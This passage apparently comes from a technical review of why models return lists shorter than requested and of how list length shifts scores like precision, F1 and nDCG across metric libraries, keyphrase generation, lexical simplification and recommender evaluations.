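Dai and Fan also asked two models to copy the row of letters, a task that requires producing the right number of items without stating it. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 letters exactly, then began to leave out blocks, leaving its copies 50 to 200 letters short. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 letters exactly, five times its counting capacity, then began to write too many. Losing track can therefore make a list too long as well as too short.

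*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses a task closer to writing an ordinary list. Two small models had to find between one and ten city scores in a long passage, list them with unnumbered bullets and then state the total. Qwen3-8B did everything correctly for 297 of 300 passages and Gemma-4-E4B for 229. Some of Gemma's failures may not involve counting, because an answer also failed if a record was missing or out of order. Qwen's result suggests that even a small model can list up to ten items without losing count. But the passage determined how many items to list, so the experiment didn't test whether a model stops at a number given in the prompt.

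### Try a topic with plenty of items

A model that can't retrieve any more items may end the list, repeat itself or start inventing facts. Running out of items is a likely cause if lists are short mainly on narrow topics, or if the output states that there are no more examples. This can be tested by switching to a topic with far more than k well-known items while keeping k, the wording and the format the same.

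*Group Think* (2025), a study of several reasoning processes working at once, has some suitable prompts, such as "List 100 distinct names given to boys" and similar requests for animals, countries, companies, verbs and other categories. Some of its categories have fewer members than others. HTML, the language of web pages, has little more than a hundred current tags, so a request for 100 of them would test what a model knows as well as whether it can produce a list of that length.

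If a model asked for 20 items returns 20 animals but only 12 novels by Updike, it probably ran out of novels. If it returns 12 of each, the requested length is more likely the cause. A full list of animals doesn't show whether Updike wrote more than 12 novels, so the evaluator still needs the number available, n, to decide whether the shorter list was an error.

For extraction, the equivalent test uses a document that clearly contains more than k items. If the model returns a short list, it may have overlooked some. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that models would omit items even with unlimited output, because a model with no fixed order to work through has no principled way to tell when its list is complete. If so, raising the token limit would not be enough, but asking the model to go through the document section by section might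 help.

### Lists that end early

If these checks don't explain why a list is short, the model produced its end token even though it had enough room, enough items and a clear number requested. No single sign identifies this cause, so the evaluator has to rule out the others.

Much of the evidence on early endings concerns words, not items. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, tests whether models can write to a given length. It has 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including answering questions, summarising texts and writing stories. Each task comes with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and each target appears as an exact length, a maximum and a minimum. The researchers gave the resulting 10,800 prompts to 26 models.

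An output of exactly the right length scores 100. One that is too short by a fraction d of the target scores 100 × e^(−5d), and one that is too long by the same fraction scores 100 × e^(−2d). With a target of 100 words, an 80-word answer scores 37 and a 120-word answer scores 67. The researchers penalise short answers more heavily because a reader can delete extra text. The table shows average scores for some of the models.

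| Model | Exact length | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.7 | 85.9 | 63.0 |

Only the first three of the 26 models in the table reached 60 when the target was an exact length. Nineteen scored above 90 when the target was a maximum, but only six did when it was a minimum, so writing enough was harder than keeping an answer short. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

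Token limits explain only some of the short outputs. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer if a model's maximum output was smaller. Among the models that fell short, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models were held back by their output limits, and the rest stopped well before theirs. Refusals and early endings rose sharply above 4,096 words and averaged more than 10% of outputs at 8,192.

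The researchers also asked models to estimate the length of their own texts. Models tended to overestimate the length of long texts that were shorter than requested. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the word count from the instruction even when its text had a different length. These errors are another reason to count items with code instead of asking the model.

Falling short of a word target is related to falling short of an item target, because in both cases the model produces the end token too soon for the number in the prompt. Items are easier to track than words, since each usually has its own line and often a number. But adding an item requires new content, while a model can reach a word target by adding detail to what it has already written. A model could list ten animals in ten words, or write 1,000 words about three.

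Training a model to write more words may not increase the number of items it returns. LongWriter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write long texts, scored 22 points higher in LIFEBench than the model it was built on when the target was 8,192 words. In the shorter version of Wu and colleagues' test, its outputs were about a quarter longer than those of Llama 3.1 8B, but it completed only 46.0% of the entries, compared with 93.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

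An evaluator can test whether the total length of the output is the cause by asking for the same number of shorter items. If a model returns only 60 floor plans when asked for 100, but returns all 100 items when asked for just a name for each floor, the total length probably caused the shortfall.

### Does preference training favour short lists?

Explanations for why models end lists early are mostly conjecture. One suggested cause is preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models preferred over alternatives. If those judges preferred brief answers, the model might have learned to stop too soon.

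Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for eight challenges in aligning AI with human values and got five. They suggest that models may be "overly optimized for conciseness or safety", but their results include only one request of this kind. Wu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuning data causes the partial answers in their test, but neither group tested its explanation.

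The earlier findings that tuned models stop sooner than base models are consistent with these suggestions. However, instruction tuning often combines preference training with example answers for the model to imitate, so comparing the base model with the finished one can't show which of these shortened the lists. Preference training also may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues found that a base model also refused long requests, which suggests that some refusals come from the general text used in the first stage of training.

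Separating the effects of the training stages would require testing the same model after each one. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* did this for counting, using public versions of OLMo 2, an open model. When the base model miscounted a list, it tended to undercount. After DPO, a form of preference training, its wrong answers shifted towards the middle of the range. The researchers looked for an explanation in the training data but didn't find one.

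An evaluator could test list length with the same public versions by giving each one the opening of a numbered list of 10, 20 or 50 animals and recording where it stops. Lists that became shorter only after the preference stage would be the first direct evidence for the explanation.

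## How a short list changes a score

A short list can raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the formula and on whether the missing items would have been correct. The common formulas use the number of items requested (k), returned (m) and available (n), and the number of correct items in the list (c).

### The formulas

Precision at k has two versions. With the fixed divisor, it is c/k, where c is the number of correct items, so an empty place lowers the score as much as a wrong item. With the returned divisor, it is c/m, where m is the number of items returned, so empty places don't count. The two versions give the same result when the list is full. Recall at k is c/n, where n is the number of relevant items.

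F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Let s be the list size used as the divisor in precision, either k or m. Substituting P = c/s and R = c/n gives a numerator of 2c²/(sn) and a denominator of c(s + n)/(sn), so F1 = 2c/(s + n). The choice of divisor therefore changes only s in this formula.

Hit rate is the share of lists with at least one correct item, so a single list scores 1 or 0. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, gives more credit to correct items near the top of a list. The table shows what happens to each score if a model leaves out one item from a list that had at least one correct item and keeps the others in order.

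| Score | Formula | A wrong item is missing | A correct item is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, fixed divisor | c/k | No change | Falls |
| Precision, returned divisor | c/m | Rises | Falls, unless every item was correct |
| Recall | c/n | No change | Falls |
| F1, fixed divisor | 2c/(k + n) | No change | Falls |
| F1, returned divisor | 2c/(m + n) | Rises | Falls |
| Hit rate | 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0 | No change | Falls only if it was the only correct item |
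| nDCG | Credit earned, divided by the credit of an ideal ranking | Rises if a correct item moves up, otherwise no change | Falls |

List length affects hit rate most when correct items are rare. If each item independently has a 10% chance of being correct, a list of ten has a 65% chance of at least one hit and a list of seven has a 52% chance.

Some evaluators use dummy filling instead of choosing a divisor. The scorer adds k − m wrong items to a short list, so its length becomes k and c stays the same. Precision is then c/k, so both precision and F1 match what the fixed divisor gives. Recall and hit rate don't change, and neither does nDCG if the dummies go at the end. The dummies have to be items that can't be correct, because a random product from the catalogue could be correct by chance.

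### An example where the winner changes

Suppose k is 10 and n is 12. System A returns ten items, of which five are correct. System B returns four items, all correct.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned items, m | 10 | 4 |
| Correct items, c | 5 | 4 |
| Recall | 5/12 = 0.42 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Precision, returned divisor | 5/10 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| F1, returned divisor | 10/22 = 0.45 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
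| Precision, fixed divisor | 5/10 = 0.50 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| F1, fixed divisor | 10/22 = 0.45 | 8/22 = 0.36 |

B has the higher F1 with the returned divisor, but A has the higher F1 with the fixed divisor. A's list is full, so its scores are the same under both rules. The ranking changes only because the two rules treat B's six empty places differently.

The result also depends on n. With the returned divisor, A scores 10/(10 + n) and B scores 8/(4 + n), which are equal when n is 20. If there are more than 20 correct items, A scores higher under both rules, because both systems' recall is so low that A's extra correct item matters more than its five wrong ones. An evaluator can therefore change which system scores higher by adding correct answers to the reference list, even if neither system's output changes.

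### What each rule rewards

Suppose B fills its six empty places with guesses and one of them is right. B now has ten items and five correct, like A. With the returned divisor, its F1 drops from 0.50 to 0.45, and with the fixed divisor, it rises from 0.36 to 0.45.

Dividing by the number of items returned discourages guessing, because another item raises expected precision only if its chance of being correct is higher than the list's current precision. B's precision is already 1.00, so no guess can raise it. F1 discourages guessing less because a correct guess also raises recall. If the next item has probability p of being correct, adding it changes expected F1 from 2c/(m + n) to 2(c + p)/(m + n + 1). This is an increase when p is greater than c/(m + n), which is half the current F1. For B, adding an item therefore raises expected F1 if the item is more than 25% likely to be correct.

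F1 also limits the benefit of returning a short list. A system that returns only the item most likely to be correct can have perfect precision, but if there are twelve correct items, its F1 can't exceed 2/13, or about 0.15.

With the fixed divisor, a wrong item doesn't lower the score and a correct one raises it, so a system should fill every slot, even with very unlikely guesses. This does little harm in reranking, where every item is in the prompt, but it is a problem when fewer than k correct items exist. In the email example from Barali and Paudel, the schema required three requests and the email contained one. With the fixed divisor, a truthful list of one and the padded list of three both have an F1 of 2/(3 + 1), or 0.50. With the returned divisor, the truthful list scores 1.00 and the padded list still scores 0.50.

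Researchers have calculated F1 at 5 for keyphrases in more than one way. In *KPDROP*, Ray Chowdhury, Park and colleagues (2021) calculate it from the available phrases when a model gives fewer than five. They warn in a footnote that *Neural Keyphrase Generation via Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rewards* (2019) introduced a different F1 at 5, which affects published comparisons.

The 2019 researchers also chose a training reward that encourages the model to generate enough keyphrases without continuing indefinitely. While the list is too short, the reward is recall, so a wrong guess doesn't lower it. Once the list is long enough, the reward discourages wrong additions.

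*An Empirical Study on Neural Keyphrase Generation* (2020) compared models trained on keyphrases in different orders, such as order of appearance in the document or shortest first. When each model wrote a single list, the number of phrases varied greatly between the versions and was the dominant factor in F1 at 10. For one type of model, the version trained on order of appearance scored 3.5 points higher than the shortest-first version.

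The researchers then used beam search, which explores several candidate outputs at once and so produces more phrases. The gap fell to 2.0 points with 10 candidates, 1.0 with 25 and 0.2 with 50, when every version could fill all ten places. The researchers attribute the narrowing mainly to the fuller lists, but beam search also changes which phrases appear, so length may not explain the whole 3.5-point gap.

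### Differences between metric libraries

Many evaluators use a software library instead of writing the formulas themselves. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, gave ten libraries the same film recommendations and the same correct answers, with k set to 20. All ten calculated precision as c/k and recall as c/n, and reported a precision of 0.058 and a recall of 0.096, but their other scores varied.

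| Score | Values reported | Main reasons for the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.475 or 1.15 | One library reported the average number of correct items per list |
| Reciprocal rank (1 divided by the rank of the first correct item) | 0.186 or 0.275 | One library added up the values for all correct items |
| Mean average precision | 0.003 to 0.073 | Libraries used different divisors, and one had a bug |
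| nDCG | 0.08 to 0.463 | Some libraries weighted items by user rating, and one did not divide by the ideal |

Average precision adds up the precision at the rank of each correct item and divides the total by a number that depends on the library. Some libraries divided by n, one by k and others by whichever was smaller, which gave 0.032, 0.023 and 0.039 for the same recommendations. In the earlier example, B's four precision values are all 1, so they add up to 4, and its average precision is 0.33 if the divisor is n and 0.40 if it is k.

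Readers often can't tell from a published definition which version of a metric a researcher used. Tamm and colleagues also checked 15 papers that introduced recommendation models, and couldn't be sure how the metrics were defined in seven of them.

All ten libraries agreed on precision in the test, but they may not agree on short lists. The recommendations came from a method that scores every film it knows, so almost all the lists must have had twenty items. With full lists, c/k and c/m are equal, so the test couldn't have revealed a library that divides by m.

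LensKit, a recommender library that was not among the ten, contains both rules. Its manual, in *Top-N Evaluation*, defines precision with the length of the list as the divisor when the list is shorter than k. LensKit's code follows this rule when it scores one list at a time, but a second version, which scores many lists together, divides by k. According to the manual, LensKit automatically uses the second version where possible. The same four items from system B could therefore have a precision of 1.00 or 0.40 in the same library. LensKit's current documentation still describes dividing by the number of items returned.

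Other libraries document the choice more clearly. Apache Spark's *RankingMetrics* specifies that precision is divided by k even if the system returns fewer items. Its documentation gives an example with three queries and a k of 15. The first two queries return ten items each, of which five and three are correct. The third query has no correct answers, so it scores zero. The mean precision at 15 is (5/15 + 3/15 + 0)/3, or 0.18. Dividing by the number of items returned would give 0.27.

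Cornac also uses k for precision and F1. TorchMetrics has a setting that replaces k with the number of documents if that is smaller. RecTools' *Precision* divides by k unless the user chooses an option that divides by n or k, whichever is smaller. That option lets a complete list score 1 when fewer than k correct items exist, but padding such a list with wrong items does not lower its score.

A library's code can differ from its documented formula. Elliot's documentation divides precision by the length of the recommended list, but its code divides by the cutoff, k. An evaluator can check which rule a library uses by scoring a list like B's and seeing whether precision is 1.00 or 0.40. The test should use the same function as the real evaluation, since LensKit's two versions give different answers.

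Recall can differ between libraries too. LensKit divides by the smaller of n and k, so a list of five correct items scores 1 at k = 5 even if ten correct items exist. This would raise B's recall from 0.33 to 0.40. When n is at least k, this version of recall equals precision with the fixed divisor.

### Ideal rankings in nDCG

nDCG adds up credit for each correct item according to its rank. In the usual version, a correct item at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.29 for tenth. A wrong item or an empty place earns nothing. The total is the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Dividing it by the DCG of an ideal ranking, with only correct items at the top, gives nDCG.

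The length of the ideal ranking plays the same role as the divisor in precision. The ideal ranking normally covers n or k places, whichever is smaller, as in the formula in the documentation for recnexteval, another evaluation library. In the example, the ideal ranking has ten correct items and a DCG of 4.54. B's four correct items have a DCG of 2.56, so its nDCG is 0.56.

A's score depends on where its five correct items are. It is 0.65 if they come first, 0.35 if they come last, and 0.55, slightly below B's, if they are at ranks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The top places carry most of the credit, so a short list can beat a full one that has more correct items, even though the ideal ranking covers all ten places.

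If the ideal ranking covers only the places that B filled, the ideal DCG is also 2.56 and B gets a perfect score. Cornac uses the normal ideal ranking for nDCG, but it also has a related score, normalised cumulative reciprocal rank (NCRR), whose ideal ranking stops at the end of the returned list if that comes before both n and k. B would score 0.56 on nDCG and 1.00 on NCRR, mostly because the ideal rankings have different lengths.

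The opposite error is to make the ideal ranking too long. If only five correct items exist and k is 10, a list of those five should score 1, but it scores 0.65 if the evaluator compares it with an ideal list of ten correct items. The written formula in Elliot's *ndcg rendle2020* adds up the ideal credit over all k places, so following it literally would cause this error.

Schmidt, Prinz and Nitschke (2024), in *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit*, found such a difference when they ran the same type of recommendation method in two libraries. On a set of 100,000 film ratings, with ten recommendations per user, nDCG was 0.3747 in RecBole and 0.3067 in LensKit. They report that when a user had only five relevant items, RecBole built the ideal ranking with five items and LensKit built it with ten. After they changed LensKit's calculation to match RecBole's,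 the scores were 0.2674 for RecBole and 0.2540 for LensKit.

The length of the ideal ranking can't explain this change by itself. A shorter ideal ranking has a lower DCG, so using one can only raise a score, but LensKit's score fell. RecBole's score also fell, even though the adjustment used its formula as the reference, so something else must have changed between the two runs.

LensKit's code from about the same time also doesn't match the researchers' description, because its ideal ranking stops at n if n is below k. The code also divides credit by log₂(i) instead of RecBole's log₂(i + 1), and gives full credit to both of the first two places. With this discount, B's nDCG would be 0.60 instead of 0.56.

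The different recall formulas probably also affected the first run. LensKit had lower precision than RecBole, at 0.2749 against 0.3187, but much higher recall, at 0.3206 against 0.2086. LensKit divides recall by no more than k, which would raise the score for users with more than ten relevant items. Schmidt and colleagues traced the remaining gap in nDCG to how the libraries calculate similarity between items. Once they had matched that calculation too, both libraries scored 0.2586 in one run on a larger set of film ratings.

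### Averages can hide very short lists

Evaluators usually score each list and then average the scores. Suppose a system produces 100 lists with k = 10. In 97 of them it returns ten items, six of them correct, and in the other three it returns only one item, which is correct. If all 100 lists had contained ten items, six of them correct, precision would have averaged 0.600.

The three short lists score 0.10 each with the fixed divisor, and the average falls to 0.585, a drop small enough to look like chance. They score 1.00 each with the returned divisor, and the average rises to 0.612. Neither average shows that three users received one item instead of ten, and the second makes the system look better because of the missing items.

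Dividing by the number of items returned has this effect because a list of one item has as much weight in the average as a list of ten. An evaluator can instead pool the lists, dividing the total number of correct items by the total number returned. In this example that gives 585/973, or 0.601, so the short lists barely affect the result. Pooling reduces the distortion, but like the average, the pooled score doesn't show that some lists were short. Separate averages for full and short lists would show this.

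Empty lists cause a further problem because c/m becomes 0/0. Some programs leave these lists out of the average, which rewards a system for returning nothing on hard queries. The Lemur Project bug report *Incorrect MAP evaluation* describes this in the Galago search engine. Galago returned one relevant document for the first of two queries and nothing for the second, and its evaluation tool reported a mean average precision of 1. When the user added a dummy irrelevant document for the second query, the score fell to the correct 0.5.

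Other software lets the evaluator avoid this. The example code in LensKit's *Documenting Experiments* includes missing lists and changes their blank scores to zero before averaging. The scoring program that NIST uses for TREC has an option to count missing queries as zero.

An empty list should not score zero if no correct items exist, as when Ivgi and colleagues asked for manga by an invented artist. Apache Spark gives zero precision and recall to every query without correct answers, so an empty list and ten invented titles would score the same. These queries need a separate measure, such as the share for which the model correctly returns an empty list.

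### Overlap between lists of different lengths

Evaluators also compare lists with each other, for example to check whether a model recommends the same items in two runs. A common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both lists by the number in at least one.

Suppose the first run returns ten items and the second returns only the first six of those. The index is 6/10, or 0.60, even though every item in the second list is also in the first. Two lists of ten get similar scores when they differ by two or three items, with an index of 0.67 if they share eight and 0.54 if they share seven. The index therefore can't be used to tell whether a model changed its recommendations or stopped early.

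The effect is similar when the lists partly disagree. If two lists of ten share six items, they contain fourteen different items and the index is 6/14, or 0.43. If the second list has only five items and shares three with the first, 60% of its items still match, but the index is 3/12, or 0.25. The index cannot exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer one.

F1 with the returned divisor also measures the overlap between two lists, here the returned list and the list of correct answers. Its formula, 2c/(m + n), divides twice the number of shared items by the combined length of the two lists. It has a similar limit, so B could not score above 0.50 with four items when twelve were correct.

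An evaluator can reduce the effect of length by dividing the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list. This gives 1.00 in the first example and 0.60 for both pairs in the second. But a list with one item scores 1.00 if that item appears anywhere in the other list, so this measure favours very short lists. For ranked lists, the evaluator can instead cut both to the length of the shorter one before calculating the Jaccard index. Both lists then have the same number of items, but a score based on one or two items is still weak evidence that two runs agree.

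## Published comparisons that list length has affected

List length has affected published comparisons in at least two fields, lexical simplification and keyphrase generation. It also complicates tests of whether recommenders treat demographic groups differently. Few of the papers report how many items each model returned, so readers have to infer much of the effect from the scores.

### Simpler words at TSAR-2022

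Lexical simplification means replacing a difficult word in a sentence with an easier one, such as "compulsory" with "mandatory". At TSAR-2022, a competition on this task, systems returned a ranked list of suggestions for each of 373 words in English sentences. A suggestion counted as correct if human annotators had also proposed it.

*UniHD at TSAR-2022 Shared Task* (Aumiller and Gertz, 2023) describes two entries that used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The first used a zero-shot prompt containing the sentence and a request for ten alternatives that were easier to understand. The second combined the answers to six prompts. The table compares both with MANTIS, the strongest rival system.

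| Share of words with a correct suggestion | GPT-3, one prompt | MANTIS | GPT-3, six prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In first place | 0.772 | 0.657 | 0.810 |
| In the first three places | 0.890 | 0.877 | 0.962 |
| In the first five places | 0.930 | 0.946 | 0.981 |
| In the first ten places | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.995 |

With one prompt, GPT-3's first suggestion was correct for 288 words, compared with 245 for MANTIS. Across all ten places, MANTIS had a correct suggestion for 365 words and GPT-3 for 352. LSBert, a baseline whose first suggestion was correct for only 60% of the words, had a correct suggestion among the ten places for 353.

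Places six to ten on GPT-3's lists added little. For 26 words, GPT-3 had no correct suggestion in the first five places, and the next five places added one for 5 of those words. For 20 words, MANTIS had no correct suggestion in the first five places, and the next five added one for 12 of them. Empty later places on GPT-3's lists would produce this pattern, but so would poor suggestions in those places.

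Aumiller and Gertz attribute the short lists to their filters, which removed repeats, the original word and any suggestion of more than two words, such as "people that are crazy" for "maniacs". For some words, the filters removed almost every suggestion. They probably removed the most for the hardest words, because GPT-3 wrote descriptions and odd word forms more often for those.

GPT-3 also sometimes gave fewer than ten suggestions before any filtering, and did so frequently when the researchers removed the labels "Context:", "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt. This shows that the count was sensitive to wording, but it doesn't explain the competition score, because the submitted prompt kept the labels. The 256-token limit doesn't explain the score either, as most outputs were far shorter.

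A setting that penalised repeated tokens could also have ended some lists early, because it made a comma or line break less likely each time one appeared. The paper doesn't report how many items the lists contained, which would show whether this happened.

GPT-3's lead disappeared in Spanish too. Its first suggestion was correct for 57% of the Spanish words, against 29% for LSBert, but when up to ten suggestions were counted, LSBert was marginally ahead, at 74.7% to 74.5%. Some of GPT-3's suggestions were in English, so wrong answers as well as missing ones contributed to the loss of its lead.

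Combining six prompts raised GPT-3's English score for the first ten suggestions to 0.995. Each prompt asked for ten suggestions, so the combined list could draw on up to sixty. Aumiller and Gertz estimate that most of the improvement came from having enough suggestions left after filtering. They didn't test this, and the scores only partly support it.

The number of correct first suggestions rose from 288 to 302. This score counts only the first item in each list, so extra length helps only if the filters had removed everything. Most of this gain probably came from the merging rule, which favoured words that several prompts had ranked highly.

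List length could explain more of the improvement further down the list. The number of words without a correct suggestion fell from 41 to 14 when the first three places counted, from 26 to 7 with five, and from 21 to 2 with ten (3, according to the paper's text). The six prompts removed a larger share of the failures as more places counted. Either filling empty places or suggesting a wider variety of words would have this effect. Three of the six prompts contained worked examples, so the second entry wasn't purely zero-shot.

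An evaluator could separate these causes by cutting each word's combined list to the number of suggestions that survived from the single prompt. Any remaining gain would come from better suggestions or a better order.

A reversal of this kind doesn't prove that lists were short, as a later experiment shows. *Unsupervised Lexical Simplification with Context Augmentation* (Wada, Baldwin and Lau, 2023) repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With one zero-shot prompt, GPT-3.5's first suggestion was correct for 82.8% of the English words, compared with 79.9% for the paper's own system, which ranks a large pool of candidates. When a correct word anywhere in the first three suggestions counted, the paper's system was ahead, at 94.1% to 92.8%. Length could explain this only if some of GPT-3.5's lists had fewer than three usable items. Another possible explanation is that its suggestions for a given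 word tended to be all good or all bad, so when the first was wrong, the second and third were rarely correct.

### Two versions of F1 at 5 for keyphrases

Keyphrase researchers have traditionally scored the first five or ten phrases on each list, although the number of correct phrases varies widely between documents. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, argued that a fixed cutoff was inappropriate. Documents average 5.3 keyphrases in KP20k, a large collection of scientific abstracts, and 15.7 in SemEval, a smaller collection. They calculated that a model that gave exactly the right phrases for every document in KP20k would have an F1 of only 0.858 at a cutoff of five and 0.626 at a cutoff of ten.

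A perfect model loses recall when a document has more correct phrases than the cutoff. With the fixed divisor, it also loses precision when a document has fewer. Yuan and colleagues' figures must include this loss, because with the returned divisor a perfect list could not score lower at 10 than at 5. The extra places would hold correct phrases or be empty.

Yet the formula in Yuan and colleagues' paper divides by the number of items returned, and their code did too, according to a footnote in *Neural Keyphrase Generation via Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rewards*. Their paper, which argued for changing the score, therefore contains both ways of treating an empty place.

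Yuan and colleagues proposed two scores with a variable cutoff. One scores only the first n phrases in the list, where n is the number of correct phrases. The other, called F1@M, scores the whole list. A perfect list scores 1 on both.

The 2019 researchers reported both F1@M and F1 at 5, but their models often returned fewer than five phrases. When a list has five or fewer phrases and precision is divided by the number returned, the two scores are identical, so the two columns of results would have been very similar. The researchers introduced dummy filling to avoid this.

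Filling made the two scores different, but it also brought back the problem that Yuan and colleagues had identified. When the scorer adds two wrong phrases to a perfect list of three, the list's F1 at 5 is 6/8, or 0.75. The rationale for filling does not explain why a document with three correct phrases should have a list of five.

Most researchers score keyphrases that appear in the document (present) separately from those that don't (absent), which makes the effect larger. The average KP20k document has 2.8 present phrases and 2.4 absent ones. Separate scoring can therefore split a complete list into two short ones, each of which the scorer fills to five.

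In the 2019 study, a basic model called catSeq gave an average of 3.8 present phrases per document, more than the number of correct ones, but only 0.7 absent phrases. If a document has two absent phrases and the model gives one of them and no others, its F1@M for absent phrases is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67, but its F1 at 5 with filling is 2/(5 + 2), or 0.29.

Filling also changed the order of some models within the study. The researchers trained several versions of catSeq with either a plain F1 reward or an adaptive reward that encourages the model to give enough phrases. Each version received either separate rewards for present and absent phrases or a single reward for all of them. The table shows the scores for present phrases on KP20k.

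| Version of catSeq | F1@M | F1 at 5, with filling |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Plain F1, separate rewards | 0.378 | 0.278 |
| Adaptive, single reward | 0.380 | 0.336 |
| Adaptive, separate rewards | 0.383 | 0.310 |

The version trained on plain F1 scored higher than the untrained one on F1@M but lower on F1 at 5. The version with a single adaptive reward scored slightly lower than the one with separate rewards on F1@M, but clearly higher on F1 at 5. The researchers report that the single reward led the model to give mostly present phrases, because those are easier to get right. Its lists of present phrases were therefore probably longer and needed fewer wrong additions to reach five. It did worse on absent phrases, with an F1@M of only 0.006, compared with 0.047 for separate rewards.

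Other researchers adopted filling, but the older version of F1 at 5 remained in use. Boudin and Aizawa (2025), in *An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation*, reviewed 52 papers and found both versions. They conclude that filling undermines direct comparison with earlier work.

The 2019 results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. For present phrases, catSeq's F1@5 with filling was 7.6 points below its F1@M. Some of that gap arises because the scorer cut longer lists at five, but filling probably accounts for much of it. Boudin and Aizawa found a difference of only 3.1 points in F1@M between the 2019 study and a model published in 2024. A reader who compared filled scores with unfilled ones could easily mistake a change in the scoring rule for several years of progress, or miss real progress.

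Undoing the filling would not make all the published scores comparable, because at least 30 of 50 papers that proposed models also simplified the reference phrases before scoring, for example by replacing digits with a symbol. When Boudin and Aizawa rescored three models, this step raised F1 at 5 for present phrases by 3.5 points. Rescoring older work is often difficult, since only eight of the 50 papers released their trained models.

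The method of producing a list can greatly affect how a model compares with others, as in Boudin and Aizawa's tests of their own model. For absent phrases, the model's single most probable output had an F1@M of 4.5 out of 100, and 13 earlier models did better. When they assembled a top five by merging phrases from 20 candidate outputs, its F1 at 5 was 8.2, higher than all 23 earlier models with a published score. As with the beam search results described earlier, length may not explain the whole difference.

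#### ChatGPT and later zero-shot models

The scoring dispute began with models trained for the task, but it also affects zero-shot comparisons. In *ChatGPT vs State-of-the-Art Models*, Martínez-Cruz, López-López and Portela (2023) told ChatGPT only that it was an assistant that extracts keyphrases, then gave it the document. The prompt did not specify the number of keyphrases, but the researchers scored F1 at 5 with dummy filling.

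They also limited each output to 40 tokens, enough for perhaps eight to ten phrases. Numbered lines or an introduction would leave room for fewer, and the last phrase could be cut off. Splitting such a list into present and absent phrases can easily leave fewer than five of each kind. ChatGPT's score could therefore include wrong phrases that the scorer added because the output limit had cut the list short. KeyBART, the main trained model in the comparison, had the same limit.

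The choice of score affected which trained model came first. For present phrases on KP20k, KeyBART had the highest F1@M, at 0.398, compared with 0.355 for Prompt Based KPG. On F1@5, Prompt Based KPG led KeyBART by 0.351 to 0.301. Prompt Based KPG's two scores may be close because its lists were usually full, or because its F1@5 was calculated without filling short lists, but the scores alone don't show which.

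The result for ChatGPT was more robust, because F1@M and F1 at 5 gave the same winner on each of three datasets. On Inspec, a collection of scientific abstracts, ChatGPT beat KeyBART on present phrases by 0.403 to 0.301 on F1@M and by 0.352 to 0.278 on F1 at 5. On DUC2001, a collection of news articles, it won by 0.292 to 0.079 on F1@M and by 0.267 to 0.023 on F1 at 5. It lost to KeyBART on KP20k by both scores.

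KeyBART's score on the news articles fell to 29% of its F1@M, and filling cannot be the only reason. Filling a list of m phrases up to five with wrong ones multiplies its F1 by (m + n)/(5 + n), where n is the number of reference phrases. This factor is at least one third if the list and the reference answers each contain at least one phrase, so some of KeyBART's correct phrases must have come after the first five.

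Newer models have tended to give too many keyphrases. Mohan, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation*, tested Llama 3, Phi-3 and GPT-4o with a prompt that again stated no number. GPT-4o's F1@M for present phrases was 56.8 out of 100 on Inspec, compared with 40.2 for the best earlier model they list. On the news collection KPTimes, it was only 11.4, compared with 56.3 for the best earlier model.

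The researchers link both results partly to length. The models favoured many long phrases, which suits Inspec, where documents average nearly ten keyphrases. KPTimes articles have about five keyphrases, which are also shorter. The change of subject may also matter, and some of the earlier models had been trained on similar news articles.

Telling Llama 3 to give only the most relevant phrases raised its F1@M for present phrases from 27.7 to 31.1 on KP20k but lowered it from 48.3 to 45.1 on Inspec. F1@5 on KP20k rose by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the first five phrases were about as good as before and that most of the gain in F1@M came from dropping later ones.

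Mohan and colleagues also combined ten outputs from the same prompt, but they controlled for length in a way that Aumiller and Gertz did not. For each document, they calculated the average number of present phrases per output, rounded it up, and kept that many from the combined list. They did the same for absent phrases. When they ranked phrases by how many outputs contained them, Phi-3's F1@M for present phrases on Inspec rose from 48.2 to 54.7. A longer list cannot explain much of that gain, since rounding up adds less than one phrase per document. The control doesn't apply to F1@5, where a combined list can fill places that a single output left empty.

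### Film recommendations and demographic descriptions

Fairness tests for recommenders often give a model the same viewing history twice, once with no personal details and once with a description such as "female", and measure how much the two lists overlap. If the description changes the length of the list, that alone can lower the overlap.

In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) study how the preparation of training data affects a film recommendation model's accuracy and its sensitivity to demographic descriptions. They argue that when output length or format varies, it is difficult to tell whether the data preparation or the generation process caused a change in the recommendations. They therefore tried to control the output before making any comparisons.

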